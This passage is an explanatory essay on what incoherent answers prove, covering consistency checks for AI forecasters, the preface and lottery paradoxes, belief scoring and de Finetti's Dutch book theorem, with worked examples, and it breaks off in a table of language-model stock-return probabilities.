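# What incoherence proves: Dutch books, exploitability and guaranteed error

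## Checking answers against each other

Answers are incoherent, in the broad sense shared by logic, probability theory and the theory of choice, when they don't fit together. Someone who says that a shop is open and also that it is shut has given two answers that cannot both be right. A forecaster who gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to a dry day is also incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. So is a customer who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, because those preferences form a circle. A listener can notice all of this without knowing the shop's hours or tomorrow's weather.

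Philosophers and statisticians have argued for about a century over what such a failure proves. The question now matters in practice because people can't directly check some of the answers AI systems give. Some systems already play chess better than anyone who might check their moves, and others answer questions about the year 2035. A judge, who evaluates the answers without knowing the true ones, can still compare them with each other.

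*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates this with football. Suppose a forecasting model puts the probability that Argentina wins the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Argentina cannot win without surviving the group stage, so the probability that it survives must be at least 50%. If the model answers 30%, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The judge needs only the rules of the tournament to see this, but cannot tell whether the 50% is too high, the 30% is too low, or both are wrong.

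This applies to people as well as machines. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) writes in *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen* that anyone 80% confident that Hillary Clinton will win a presidential election should be at least 80% confident that a Democrat will.

### The form of a check

Call one answer that a system gives to one question an output. It may be a yes or no, a probability, or a choice between options. A consistency check takes several outputs and tests whether they stand in the relation that the true answers must have. Fluri and colleagues write the rule behind such a check in two halves. P is a relation among the questions, which the judge can verify by reading them. Q is a relation among answers. The rule holds that

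P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ),

where the x's are the questions and the y's are their true answers, which nobody in the room may know. Now put the system's outputs in place of the y's. If they break Q, they cannot all be the true answers, because the true answers satisfy Q. At least one output is in error. The argument assumes that true answers exist, and it never asks what they are.

Software engineers have long tested programs this way, under the name metamorphic testing. For forecasts, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, work with ten such rules. Here are some from the two papers, with p for the stated probability:

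| How the questions are related (P) | What the answers must satisfy (Q) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B is the negation of A | p(A) + p(B) = 1 | Women hold over half of the US Senate in 2035; they hold half or less |
| B rewords A | p(A) = p(B) | Two phrasings of one question about banana exports |
| B follows from A | p(A) ≤ p(B) | Argentina wins the cup; Argentina survives the group stage |
| One question joins two others with "and" | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | Any two events and their combination |
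| The same running total, at later and later dates | The figures never fall | How many people will have climbed Everest by year X |
| A chess position with one legal move, and the position after that move | Equal evaluations | A king in check with a single square to go to |

The chess rule shows why the method appeals to people who worry about systems stronger than themselves. A player with only one legal move has no decision to make, so playing it cannot change the value of the position. If an engine's evaluation jumps after that move, the engine has misjudged at least one of the two positions, and an amateur can see this without knowing who is winning.

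A violation proves an error only if P really holds. The judge can check this without knowing the answers, but can still get it wrong. Two sentences that look like paraphrases may describe slightly different events, which can properly have different probabilities. Fluri and colleagues therefore checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand, and concede that they may have missed some faulty ones.

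Passing a check, however, proves very little. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of surviving the group stage satisfies the rule, but both numbers could still be badly wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything.

### Worlds and the coherent region

Each check covers one relation. To judge whether a whole set of answers fits together, the judge needs a list of worlds. A world is one complete way in which all the questions asked could turn out together. It only has to be specific enough to make each of the propositions in play true or false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011). The two Argentina questions have three worlds: Argentina goes out in the group stage, Argentina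 survives it but fails to win the tournament, or Argentina wins. The tournament's rules exclude a fourth combination, winning without surviving the group stage.

Yes-or-no answers are consistent if there is a world in which all of them are true, even if it is not the actual one. For example, someone who said before the tournament that Argentina would win and Spain would not gave consistent answers, but both were wrong because Spain won.

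The corresponding word for probabilities is "coherent". A list of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability function gives exactly these values. (Fluri and colleagues use "consistent" for probabilities too, but keeping the words apart helps because the theorems differ.) The definition has a simple picture, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (Pettigrew, 2013) credits to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

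Write each world as a list of ones and zeros, 1 for each proposition that is true there and 0 for each that is false. Take a proposition A and its negation, "not A". They have two worlds: (1, 0), where A is true, and (0, 1), where A is false. A probability function spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds, and the probability of any proposition is the weight on the worlds where it is true. If the first world gets weight t, the second gets 1 − t, and the stated probabilities come out as

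t × (1, 0) + (1 − t) × (0, 1) = (t, 1 − t).

Each pair of probabilities for A and "not A" is a point in a square, with the probability of A along the bottom and the probability of "not A" up the side. The coherent pairs are exactly the points (t, 1 − t) with t from 0 to 1, which form the straight line from (0, 1) at the top left to (1, 0) at the bottom right. With longer lists of answers too, the coherent ones are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds. They make up the coherent region, whose corners are the worlds. For the two Argentina questions, the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It consists of the pairs whose second number is at least as large as the first, so the forecast of 50% and 30% falls outside it.

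Yes-or-no answers fit on the same square if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A system that says yes to both A and "not A" is at (1, 1), the top right corner, which is as far from the line as a pair of answers can be.

A system that answers 0.6 for A and 0.6 for "not A" gives the point (0.6, 0.6), which lies above the line because the two numbers add up to 1.2. This is a much milder failure than a flat contradiction, because either number would be coherent if the other were 0.4. It is also about the simplest incoherent forecast, and it illustrates most of what the theorems imply about incoherence.

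Paleka and colleagues use nearly the same case: a forecaster that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% probability of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A third candidate could in principle win, so the two outcomes are not quite A and "not A", and there is an additional world, (0, 0), in which neither party wins. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 are incoherent with or without that world, because they add up to more than 1. But 0.4 and 0.4 are coherent for two parties out of several and incoherent for a proposition and its negation. Judging coherence correctly therefore requires the right list of worlds.

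### Two conclusions that people draw

People who see probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A tend to conclude that some output is wrong or that the system is exploitable, and often they conclude both. A system is exploitable if a sure loss can be constructed from its own outputs. Paleka and colleagues write that an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from prices that do not fit together, could make money from the 60% and 60% forecast. If the system buys a ticket worth $1 if A is true for 60 cents, and a ticket worth $1 if A is false for another 60 cents, it has spent $1.20 on tickets that will pay exactly $1 in total. De Finetti's Dutch book theorem shows that a sure loss can be constructed from any incoherent list of probabilities.

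Exploitability and guaranteed error are different, and one can occur without the other. Two history books that give different years for the same battle contain at least one false statement, whether or not anyone bets on the date. Now suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa. A waiter might charge a small fee for each swap, but it is hard to say what the customer has got wrong, because there is no fact about tea for a preference to match or miss.

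The two claims also need different premises. Concluding that an output is wrong requires the judge to assume that the right answers, whatever they are, are consistent with each other. To predict that a system will lose money, the judge has to assume that it acts on its outputs, that it accepts the bets as a package, and that someone offers them. A system is "exploitable" if bets that guarantee it a loss can be constructed, whether or not anyone ever offers them.

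A system that avoids exploitation in this sense can still lose. A forecaster who answers 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A is coherent, but if A is very unlikely, a better-informed bettor will probably do well against these numbers. That bettor needs the information and still runs some risk, whereas a bettor can profit from answers of 0.6 and 0.6 without information or luck.

### What makes a probability wrong

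A yes is wrong if the true answer is no, but it is much less clear when "60%" is wrong. The claim that at least one output must be in error means different things on different accounts of what makes a probability wrong.

The World Cup result does little to show whether a forecaster's probability was wrong. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in extra time in the final on 19 July 2026, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026), so "Argentina wins" was false and "Argentina survives the group stage" was true. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning could reasonably defend that number by saying that the team came within one goal of the title, and that things given a 50% probability are supposed to fail half the time.

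Philosophers have proposed several standards for the right probability, and three of them give different probabilities for heads in the following case. A coin is weighted to land on one side 70% of the time. The forecaster knows this but doesn't know which side the weight favours. It favours tails, but the next toss will land heads.

If the standard is the truth, the answer is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this view as part of the philosopher James Joyce's argument for coherence, in which the ideal probability is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, and closer is better. If the standard is objective chance, the answer is 0.3, the coin's tendency to land heads. If the standard is the best probability on the available evidence, the answer is 0.5, because nothing the forecaster knows favours either side.

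On the truth standard, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is wrong by some amount. The coherent answers 0.6 and 0.4 contain errors, just as the incoherent answers 0.6 and 0.6 do, so the judge learns almost nothing from hearing that the incoherent forecaster is wrong somewhere. An informative claim has to compare the size of the error with the error of some other answer.

Objective chance gives the claim more content. The chances of A and "not A" at any moment add up to 1, so they lie on the line, and a pair of answers off the line must get at least one of the chances wrong. Pettigrew's *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) attributes to Alan Hájek the view that chance is to a degree of belief what truth is to a plain belief. The idea is close to David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Jenann Ismael quotes in *Raid! Dissolving the Big, Bad Bug* (2008). Under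 that principle, a rational believer who knew that an event had a 50% chance would believe to degree 50% that it would occur, unless they had information from the future. In an earlier argument, Pettigrew measured a belief's quality by its closeness to chance, but *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* (2013) goes back to closeness to the truth.

Many questions seem to have no objective chance, or only a trivial one. A chess position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and the year of a battle is already settled. For such questions, the chance standard either does not apply or is the same as the truth standard. Chances also change over time, so a forecaster who gave a probability for A on Monday and for "not A" on Friday could match the chance both times and still produce numbers that add up to 1.2.

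The remaining standard is the evidence, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call a forecast unreasonable. Evidence can support a definite probability for a settled question, such as the year of a battle, as well as for an open one. If it supports exactly one probability for each proposition, and those probabilities are coherent, the argument about chance also applies here, so the evidence cannot support both answers of 0.6.

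Philosophers disagree about the first "if". Suppose the evidence is thin, and a reasonable person could give A any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, provided that "not A" gets the remainder. Then 0.6 for A is acceptable as part of the pair (0.6, 0.4), and 0.6 for "not A" is acceptable as part of (0.4, 0.6). Only the combination of the two is wrong. Anyone who takes this view of evidence can still object to the forecaster, but can no longer say that "at least one of these numbers is wrong". This does not apply to yes-or-no answers, because each of them is true or false on its own.

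## Contradictory yes-or-no answers: how many must be false

If no possible world makes all of a system's yes-or-no answers true, then at least one of them is false in the actual world.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) describes a notice announcing that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. A student on the way there meets Bright, hears that he has an appointment elsewhere, and infers that Dullard is lecturing. A system could instead answer yes to "Dullard or Bright is lecturing", no to "Bright is lecturing" and no to "Dullard is lecturing". At least one of these answers must be false, because either the notice was wrong, or Bright is lecturing, or Dullard is.

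### Contradiction and silence

Suppose instead that the system gives the first two answers and none about Dullard. It has missed an easy inference, but everything it has said could be true. Logicians would say that the statements it accepts are not closed under logic, because they imply a statement it hasn't accepted. The same is true of a system that accepts A and "if A then B" but says nothing about B. Such a system is incomplete, but the judge can be sure that one of its answers is false only if it also denies B.

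Every finite list of answers is incomplete, because each statement has infinitely many logical consequences ("A or B", "A or C" and so on). To hold a missing consequence against the system, a judge has to ask about it, and the system may then say yes.

A set of statements can also be both closed and inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so such a set contains every statement along with its negation, and half of its statements are false.

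### Counting the false answers

Contradictory answers often guarantee more than one error. If ten history books give ten different years for the same battle, at least nine of them are wrong.

In general, given n answers, if the largest group that could all be true together has k members, then at least n − k of the answers are false, whatever the world is like. The answers that are actually true form such a group, so there are at most k of them.

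| Answers | n | k | Must be false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; not A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The three answers about the lecture | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Ten different years for one battle | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 99 claims, and "at least one of those 99 is false" | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |

If the 99 claims are logically independent, the 100 answers in the last row form a minimal contradiction, meaning that if any one of them is removed, the rest can all be true together. A contradictory pair is also minimal, but at least half of its answers must be false, compared with at least a hundredth here.

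The judge cannot show from the answers alone that more than n − k of them are false. The answers in the largest consistent group could all be true, and then exactly the other n − k would be false.

Finding the largest consistent group can take a great deal of computation when there are many answers with complicated logical connections. The judge can get a weaker result with less computation by looking for contradictions that share no answers. Each contradiction includes at least one false answer, so 20 contradictory pairs with no answers in common, among 100 answers, prove that at least 20 are false, whether or not the other 60 are true.

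### How probable the answers can be

The count has a counterpart in probabilities. In every world, at least one member of an inconsistent set is false. Now average the number of false members over the worlds, weighting each world by its probability. An average of numbers that are all at least 1 is itself at least 1. But this average is also the sum of the members' separate probabilities of being false, because each member adds 1 to the count in exactly the worlds where it is false. Writing u for the probability that an answer is false,

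u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≥ 1.

By the same argument the sum is at least n − k. It makes no difference whose probabilities these are, provided they are coherent.

Logicians usually know this result as a theorem about deduction. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, where a statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem to Patrick Suppes in 1966 and treats it as the first main result of Ernest Adams's probability logic. The two versions are equivalent. If some premises entail C, they are inconsistent with "not C", so the uncertainties of the premises and "not C" add up to at least 1. The uncertainty of "not C" is 1 minus that of C, and rearranging gives the theorem.

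Edgington explains it with a matchbox of length 1. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, have to lie lengthwise in it. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches stand for two statements with probabilities of 90% and 80%, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The probability that at least one is false is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of their uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. If John is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure of what Bright told him, he has to be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing.

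With many premises, the theorem guarantees much less. In a minimal contradiction, each answer is the only false one in some possible world. If there are 100 answers and the probability is spread evenly over those worlds, each answer is 99% probable. In a contradictory pair, by contrast, at least one answer has a probability of 50% or less. So a judge who finds a large minimal contradiction knows that at least one answer is false but has no reason to doubt any particular answer very much. Adams and Levine advise in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that someone who needs all their premises, each with uncertainty ε, can use only about 1/ε premises before the conclusion may be totally improbable.

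Their other remedy is redundancy. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the reports, but it would be rash to believe it. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer, because it remains true even if 29 of those 629 reports are false. If each report has a 1% chance of being false, the expected number of false ones among the 629 is 6.29. The chance that 30 or more are false is then at most 6.29/30, or 21%, even if the errors are correlated.

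### The preface paradox

An author who checks every claim in a long book, and knows that such books usually contain errors, ends up with a minimal contradiction in good faith. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, starts from the custom of thanking colleagues and taking the blame for any remaining mistakes. Some authors go further and say that there are mistakes. R. L. Wilder, for example, refers to "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" in the preface to a 1952 mathematics textbook. Such an author believes each statement in the book and also that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, and the author can see that. Yet Makinson writes that the author has learnt from experience and is behaving rationally.

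Suppose the book contains 200 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one is false is about 87%. The author therefore has good reason to believe that something in the book is false, but adding that belief to the other 200 makes the set inconsistent.

Adding the preface raises the guaranteed number of false beliefs from none to one, but it raises the expected number only from 2 to about 2.13. Leaving the preface out would restore consistency without correcting any errors in the chapters. Including it also guarantees that at least one of the author's beliefs is true, as Easwaran (2015) observes in *Dr. Truthlove*, since either the preface is right or every claim in the book's body is.

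The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox has the same structure. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough to justify believing that one particular ticket will lose, it is enough to justify believing the same of each of the others. Someone who holds all these beliefs, and also believes that one ticket will win, has beliefs that can't all be true.

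### Is consistency a requirement?

Nobody in this debate disputes that one of the beliefs is false. *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* (Littlejohn, 2024) separates that point from the contested claim that rational beliefs must be consistent. If every belief in a collection is true, or amounts to knowledge, the collection has to be consistent. But a rational belief can be false, so a collection of rational beliefs might conceivably be inconsistent.

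Easwaran names Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan, and Igor Douven with Timothy Williamson among those who answer the preface paradox by insisting on consistency. The obvious argument for their view is that belief aims at truth, and an inconsistent set must contain at least one false belief. People also use their beliefs as premises. Someone who believes two things ordinarily feels free to believe both together, and if the book's author does this 199 times, the result is a belief that the whole book is correct, which contradicts the preface. Combining beliefs makes matters worse here. The original inconsistency guaranteed only that at least one of 201 beliefs was false, but now the author holds two beliefs that directly contradict each other, and the belief that the whole book is correct has a probability of 13%.

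So anyone who tolerates the author's inconsistency must also give up closure, at least for long conjunctions. Richard Foley and David Christensen accept this. Both defend the Lockean thesis, which says that it is rational to believe a statement exactly when it is rational to be confident enough of it. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* surveys the view and its critics. The uncertainties in an inconsistent set of beliefs must add up to at least 1. If belief requires a probability of at least 99%, each uncertainty is at most 0.01, so an inconsistent set needs at least 100 members. At a threshold of 60%, three members are enough. Two are never enough if the threshold is above 50%, so the view still rules out believing both A and "not A".

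Raising the threshold to 100% would rule out every inconsistent set, and some philosophers equate belief with certainty. But Siscoe points out that people are certain of very little, so they would have to stop believing most of what they now believe.

Littlejohn defends tolerating inconsistent beliefs with the example of a visitor's book in which each guest writes an interesting fact, until the last guest writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. Suppose every entry, including the last, deserves belief on its own. A reader who insists on consistency could reject the last entry, but only by dogmatically assuming that the others contain no mistakes. Dropping a few earlier entries at random would be arbitrary, dropping just the false one requires knowing which it is, and believing nothing in the book is far too sceptical. This seems right to the extent that the reader has no better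 evidence against one entry than against another. The defender of consistency can then reply only that "believe" is too strong a word for the attitude the reader should take to the entries.

Makinson has changed his view. In 1965 he tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set is not, and he admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change something to have a rational set. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, counts among the lessons of the two paradoxes that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and that joining conclusions with "and" is unreliable when the reasoning is uncertain.

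### Scoring true and false beliefs

One way to get past a clash of intuitions is to score sets of beliefs and see which ones lose. Easwaran, who has also argued for the approach with Branden Fitelson, gives a true belief a fixed reward and a false one a fixed penalty, and adds them up. Suspending judgment scores 0. A set of beliefs is dominated if some one alternative scores better in every world. (Probabilities can be dominated too, under a different score.)

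Suppose a true belief scores 1 point and a false one scores −2. Someone who believes both A and "not A" then scores −1 in every world, because one of the two beliefs is true and the other false. Suspending judgment on both scores 0 in every world, so it dominates believing both.

Now take a lottery with ten tickets and one winner. Someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of the ten will win. In every world nine of the "will lose" beliefs are true and one is false, and the belief that some ticket wins is true. That makes ten true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 10 − 2 = 8. Here is how some alternatives do:

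| Beliefs | Score if ticket 10 wins | Score if another ticket wins |
|---|---|---|
| Every ticket loses; one ticket wins | 8 | 8 |
| Tickets 1 to 9 lose; one ticket wins; no view on ticket 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Tickets 1 to 9 lose; ticket 10 wins; one ticket wins | 11 | 5 |
| One ticket wins; no view on any particular ticket | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows are consistent, and each beats the inconsistent set in one world and loses to it in nine. The last row is the cautious, consistent position many people would recommend, and the inconsistent set dominates it.

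To show that nothing dominates the inconsistent set, suppose that all ten tickets are equally likely to win. Believing that a given ticket loses then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average, while suspending judgment earns 0 and believing that the ticket wins averages −1.7. The belief that one of the tickets wins always earns 1. So no other combination of attitudes to these eleven statements can average more than 10 × 0.7 + 1 = 8. An alternative that scored above 8 in every world would average more than 8, so no such alternative exists. Easwaran uses probabilities only to prove this result, and the believer doesn't need to have any.

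The same method justifies the beliefs of the author of the 200 claims. With these points, a belief gains points on average when its probability is above two thirds, which is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward. Each claim in the book, at 99%, is well above that threshold, and so is the preface, at 87%.

The counting bound explains why a pair fails this test while larger sets can pass. At least one of n inconsistent beliefs is false in every world, so the set scores at most (n − 1) − 2, which is −1 for a pair. A larger penalty for false beliefs rules out larger inconsistent sets. With a penalty of 99 points, every inconsistent set of fewer than 100 beliefs scores below zero in every world, so suspending judgment, which scores zero, dominates it.

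Scoring also supports a modest form of closure. Suppose someone believes that Argentina will win the World Cup and has no view on whether it will survive the group stage. Replacing that belief with the belief that Argentina will survive the group stage would never lower the score, and would raise it if Argentina survived the group stage and then lost. So someone who believes a statement does well to believe whatever follows from it alone. The argument doesn't extend to what follows from several beliefs together. In the ten-ticket lottery, for example, the separate beliefs that each ticket will lose together imply that every ticket loses, which is false in every world.

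These verdicts depend on the penalty for a false belief being larger than the reward for a true one. If both are 1 point, believing both A and "not A" scores 0, the same as suspending judgment. Siscoe reports an objection from Florian Steinberger, who asks what justifies the larger penalty apart from the conviction that contradictions are irrational. If nothing else does, the scoring cannot also explain why contradictions are irrational. Matthew Hewson answers by counting only the worlds that a set of beliefs leaves open. An inconsistent set leaves none open, so it can never do well, but this approach brings back closure and no longer tolerates the inconsistent beliefs in the preface paradox.

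Julien Dutant and Fitelson change the scoring so that a belief earns points only if the believer is in a position to know it (Siscoe also describes this version). Many philosophers think that nobody can know a ticket will lose just from the odds, so the ten lottery beliefs no longer earn points. The author may well be in a position to know most of the claims in the book, so the preface beliefs can stay even though they are inconsistent.

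## The Dutch book theorem: incoherent probabilities as a sure loss

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, remarked in passing in 1926 that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". A book is a set of bets. De Finetti had the same idea independently a couple of years later and developed it much further, mainly in a long paper of 1937 and a textbook that came out in English in 1974.

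De Finetti called a list of probabilities coherent when no set of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss. His theorem shows that a list is coherent exactly when some probability function gives the stated values.

### Betting at a system's own prices

Here, a bet is a ticket that pays a fixed sum, the stake, if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A system that gives the proposition a probability p values a ticket with stake S at p × S. If p is 60%, a ticket with a $10 stake is worth $6. Someone who buys it at that price gains $4 if the proposition is true and loses $6 if it is false. Weighted by the system's own probabilities, 60% and 40%, these outcomes average to zero, so the system should consider the bet fair and be as willing to sell the ticket for $6 as to buy it.

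The bettor chooses the propositions, the stakes and who buys each ticket. The system sets only the prices, through its probabilities. The price of several tickets together is the sum of their separate prices, an assumption that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* calls the Package Principle.

Probability has three axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a set of bets that is sure to lose money for anyone who violates one of them. The first axiom rules out negative probabilities. A system that gives a proposition a probability of −10% would pay a bettor 10 cents to take a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, so it loses money either way. The second axiom assigns probability 1 to anything that must be true. A system that is only 90% sure that it will either rain or not rain tomorrow would sell a $1 ticket on that for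 90 cents and then have to pay out the dollar.

The third axiom, additivity, applies to two propositions that cannot both be true. The probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning its next match, a 30% chance of drawing and a 70% chance of winning or drawing. The bettor sells the forecaster a $1 ticket on a win for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on a draw for 30 cents, and buys a $1 ticket on "win or draw" from the forecaster for 70 cents. The forecaster's gains and losses are as follows:

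| Result | Ticket on a win (bought) | Ticket on a draw (bought) | Ticket on "win or draw" (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +$0.50 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Draw | −$0.50 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |
| Defeat | −$0.50 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.10 |

Whatever the forecaster collects on the separate tickets, they pay out on the joint one. They therefore lose 10 cents whatever the result, because they paid 80 cents for the separate tickets and received only 70 for the joint one. If the forecaster had given "win or draw" 90%, the bettor would have made the same three trades in reverse.

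These recipes don't quite amount to a proof, because the judge may not have asked the questions that an axiom connects. Suppose a system is asked only about A, B and "A and B", and gives them 70%, 70% and 20%. No single axiom relates just these three numbers, but no probability function fits them, because two propositions with 70% each must overlap by at least 40%. A bettor can still make a Dutch book by selling the system a $1 ticket on A and another on B for 70 cents each, and buying a $1 ticket on "A and B" from it for 20 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 overall and then owes at most $1 net, so the bettor gains at least 20 cents whichever propositions are true.

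### A plane that separates the outputs from the worlds

A general proof has to produce a book against any incoherent list, and de Finetti's geometry does so. Write the stated probabilities as a list p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and a world as a list w of ones and zeros. Let bᵢ be the stake on question i, positive if the bettor buys the ticket and negative if the bettor sells it. The whole set of tickets costs the bettor

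b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ,

and in world w it pays the bettor

b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₙwₙ.

A negative cost means the bettor receives money, and a negative payout means the bettor owes money. The cost and the payout are the same expression, evaluated at p for the cost and at w for the payout. The bettor needs stakes that make this expression larger at every world w than at p.

The bettor needs a flat surface with p on one side and all the worlds on the other. With two questions this surface is a line, with three it is a plane, and the same idea extends to any number. If p is outside the coherent region, such a plane always exists. Let p* be the point in the region nearest to p, and consider the plane through p* at right angles to the line from p* to p. No world can be on the same side of this plane as p. If one were, the straight path from p* to that world would at first get closer to p. Every point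 on that path is coherent, so p* would not be the nearest coherent point. Moving the plane slightly toward p therefore leaves p on one side and every world on the other.

The coefficients in the plane's equation are the stakes, bᵢ = pᵢ* − pᵢ. With these stakes, the bettor's profit in every world is at least the squared distance from p to p*.

Suppose a system assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.6 to "not A". The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), so both stakes are −0.1, and the bettor sells the system a ticket on each that pays 10 cents if it wins. The system pays 6 cents for each ticket and collects 10 cents from the winning one, so it loses 2 cents either way. The loss in dollars matches the squared distance, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, as it should.

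The same picture proves the converse, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955. If p is coherent, it is a weighted average of worlds, so the cost of any set of tickets is the same weighted average of their payouts. An average can't be smaller than every number in it, so in at least one world the tickets pay the bettor no more than they cost.

A coherent system may still accept a bet that can lose money but never make any. If it is certain of A, it will pay $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger version of the converse that would rule out this bet too, but that version holds only if every possible world has nonzero probability.

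The converse, like coherence itself, depends on the list of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who bets against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over. The rules of logic allow the claim to be false, so a probability of 95% for it doesn't break them, yet anyone who bought the ticket at that price would be sure of a profit. Someone who already knows the result of a match can also take money without risk from a perfectly coherent forecaster who doesn't. So a "sure" loss must mean a loss in every world on the list the judge used to assess coherence. Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only a finite number of bets.

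### The guaranteed profit is also an error

The theorem sorts lists into coherent and incoherent, but 0.6 and 0.6 is clearly a smaller offence than 0.9 and 0.9. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to measure the offence in AI systems by the size of the best book against it. The total stake needs a limit, because doubling every stake doubles the profit. Andrews limits it to 1, counting tickets bought and tickets sold alike. The guaranteed profit is then

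L(p) = max over b of min over w of [ b₁(w₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ) ], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

The bettor picks the stakes, and the world that is worst for the bettor fixes the profit.

Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a standard type of problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The goal is to maximize the guaranteed profit t, and the constraints are that the bettor earns at least t in each world and the stakes stay within the limit. The computing time grows only moderately with the number of questions and worlds, but 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions already produce more than a million worlds.

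L(p) looks like a fact about money, but it equals something that has nothing to do with betting:

L(p) = min over coherent q of max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

Each coherent list q has a largest deviation from the outputs. The right-hand side is the smallest value of this largest deviation over all coherent lists.

The more useful half of the equation is that, for any stakes within the limit and any coherent list q, the guaranteed profit is at most the largest deviation between q and p. Since q is a weighted average of worlds, the bettor's profit, averaged over the worlds with the same weights, is b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ). The profit in the worst world can't be more than this average, and the average can't be more than the largest deviation because the stakes add up to at most 1.

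If the right probabilities are coherent, they are one of those lists. A book that earns 10 cents per dollar of stake therefore proves that at least one output is off by at least 10 percentage points, even though the judge doesn't know the right probabilities.

For the other half, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the minimax theorem from the theory of games. Imagine that an opponent of the bettor chooses the world, by lottery if that helps. It doesn't help, since an average of several profits is never below the smallest of them. But it means that the opponent is in effect choosing a coherent list q, and the guaranteed profit becomes

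max over b of min over q of [ b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ) ].

In the problem as written, the bettor chooses the stakes first and the opponent replies. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent chooses q first, because the profit is linear in each player's choice and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded. A bettor who knows q will put the whole stake on the output furthest from it, buying if the output is too low and selling if it is too high, and will earn exactly that deviation. The opponent therefore chooses the q that makes the largest deviation as small as possible, which gives the formula.

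The second half means that the judge can't do any better. Some coherent list lies within L(p) of every output, and the judge can't rule out from the outputs alone that this list is the right one.

If the system assigns 0.6 to both A and "not A", the bettor sells it a ticket that pays 50 cents if A is true and another that pays 50 cents if A is false. The system pays 30 cents for each ticket, 60 cents in total, and gets 50 cents back in either case, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of 10 cents, or 0.1 dollars. The nearest coherent pair by this measure is (0.5, 0.5), which changes each output by 0.1. If the right pair is instead (0.6, 0.4), the first output is right and the second is off by 0.2. Whichever coherent pair is right, at least one output is off by 0.1 or more.

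Andrews and Sarkar's data include a less tidy case. They asked language models for the probability that a stock's return on the next trading day, in units of its recent standard deviation, would fall in various ranges. One set of answers contained these three:

| Range of the return | Stated probability | Bettor's trade | Nearest coherent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy, stake ⅓ | 0.4111 |
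| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy, stake ⅓ | 0.3944 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell, stake ⅓ | 0.8056 |

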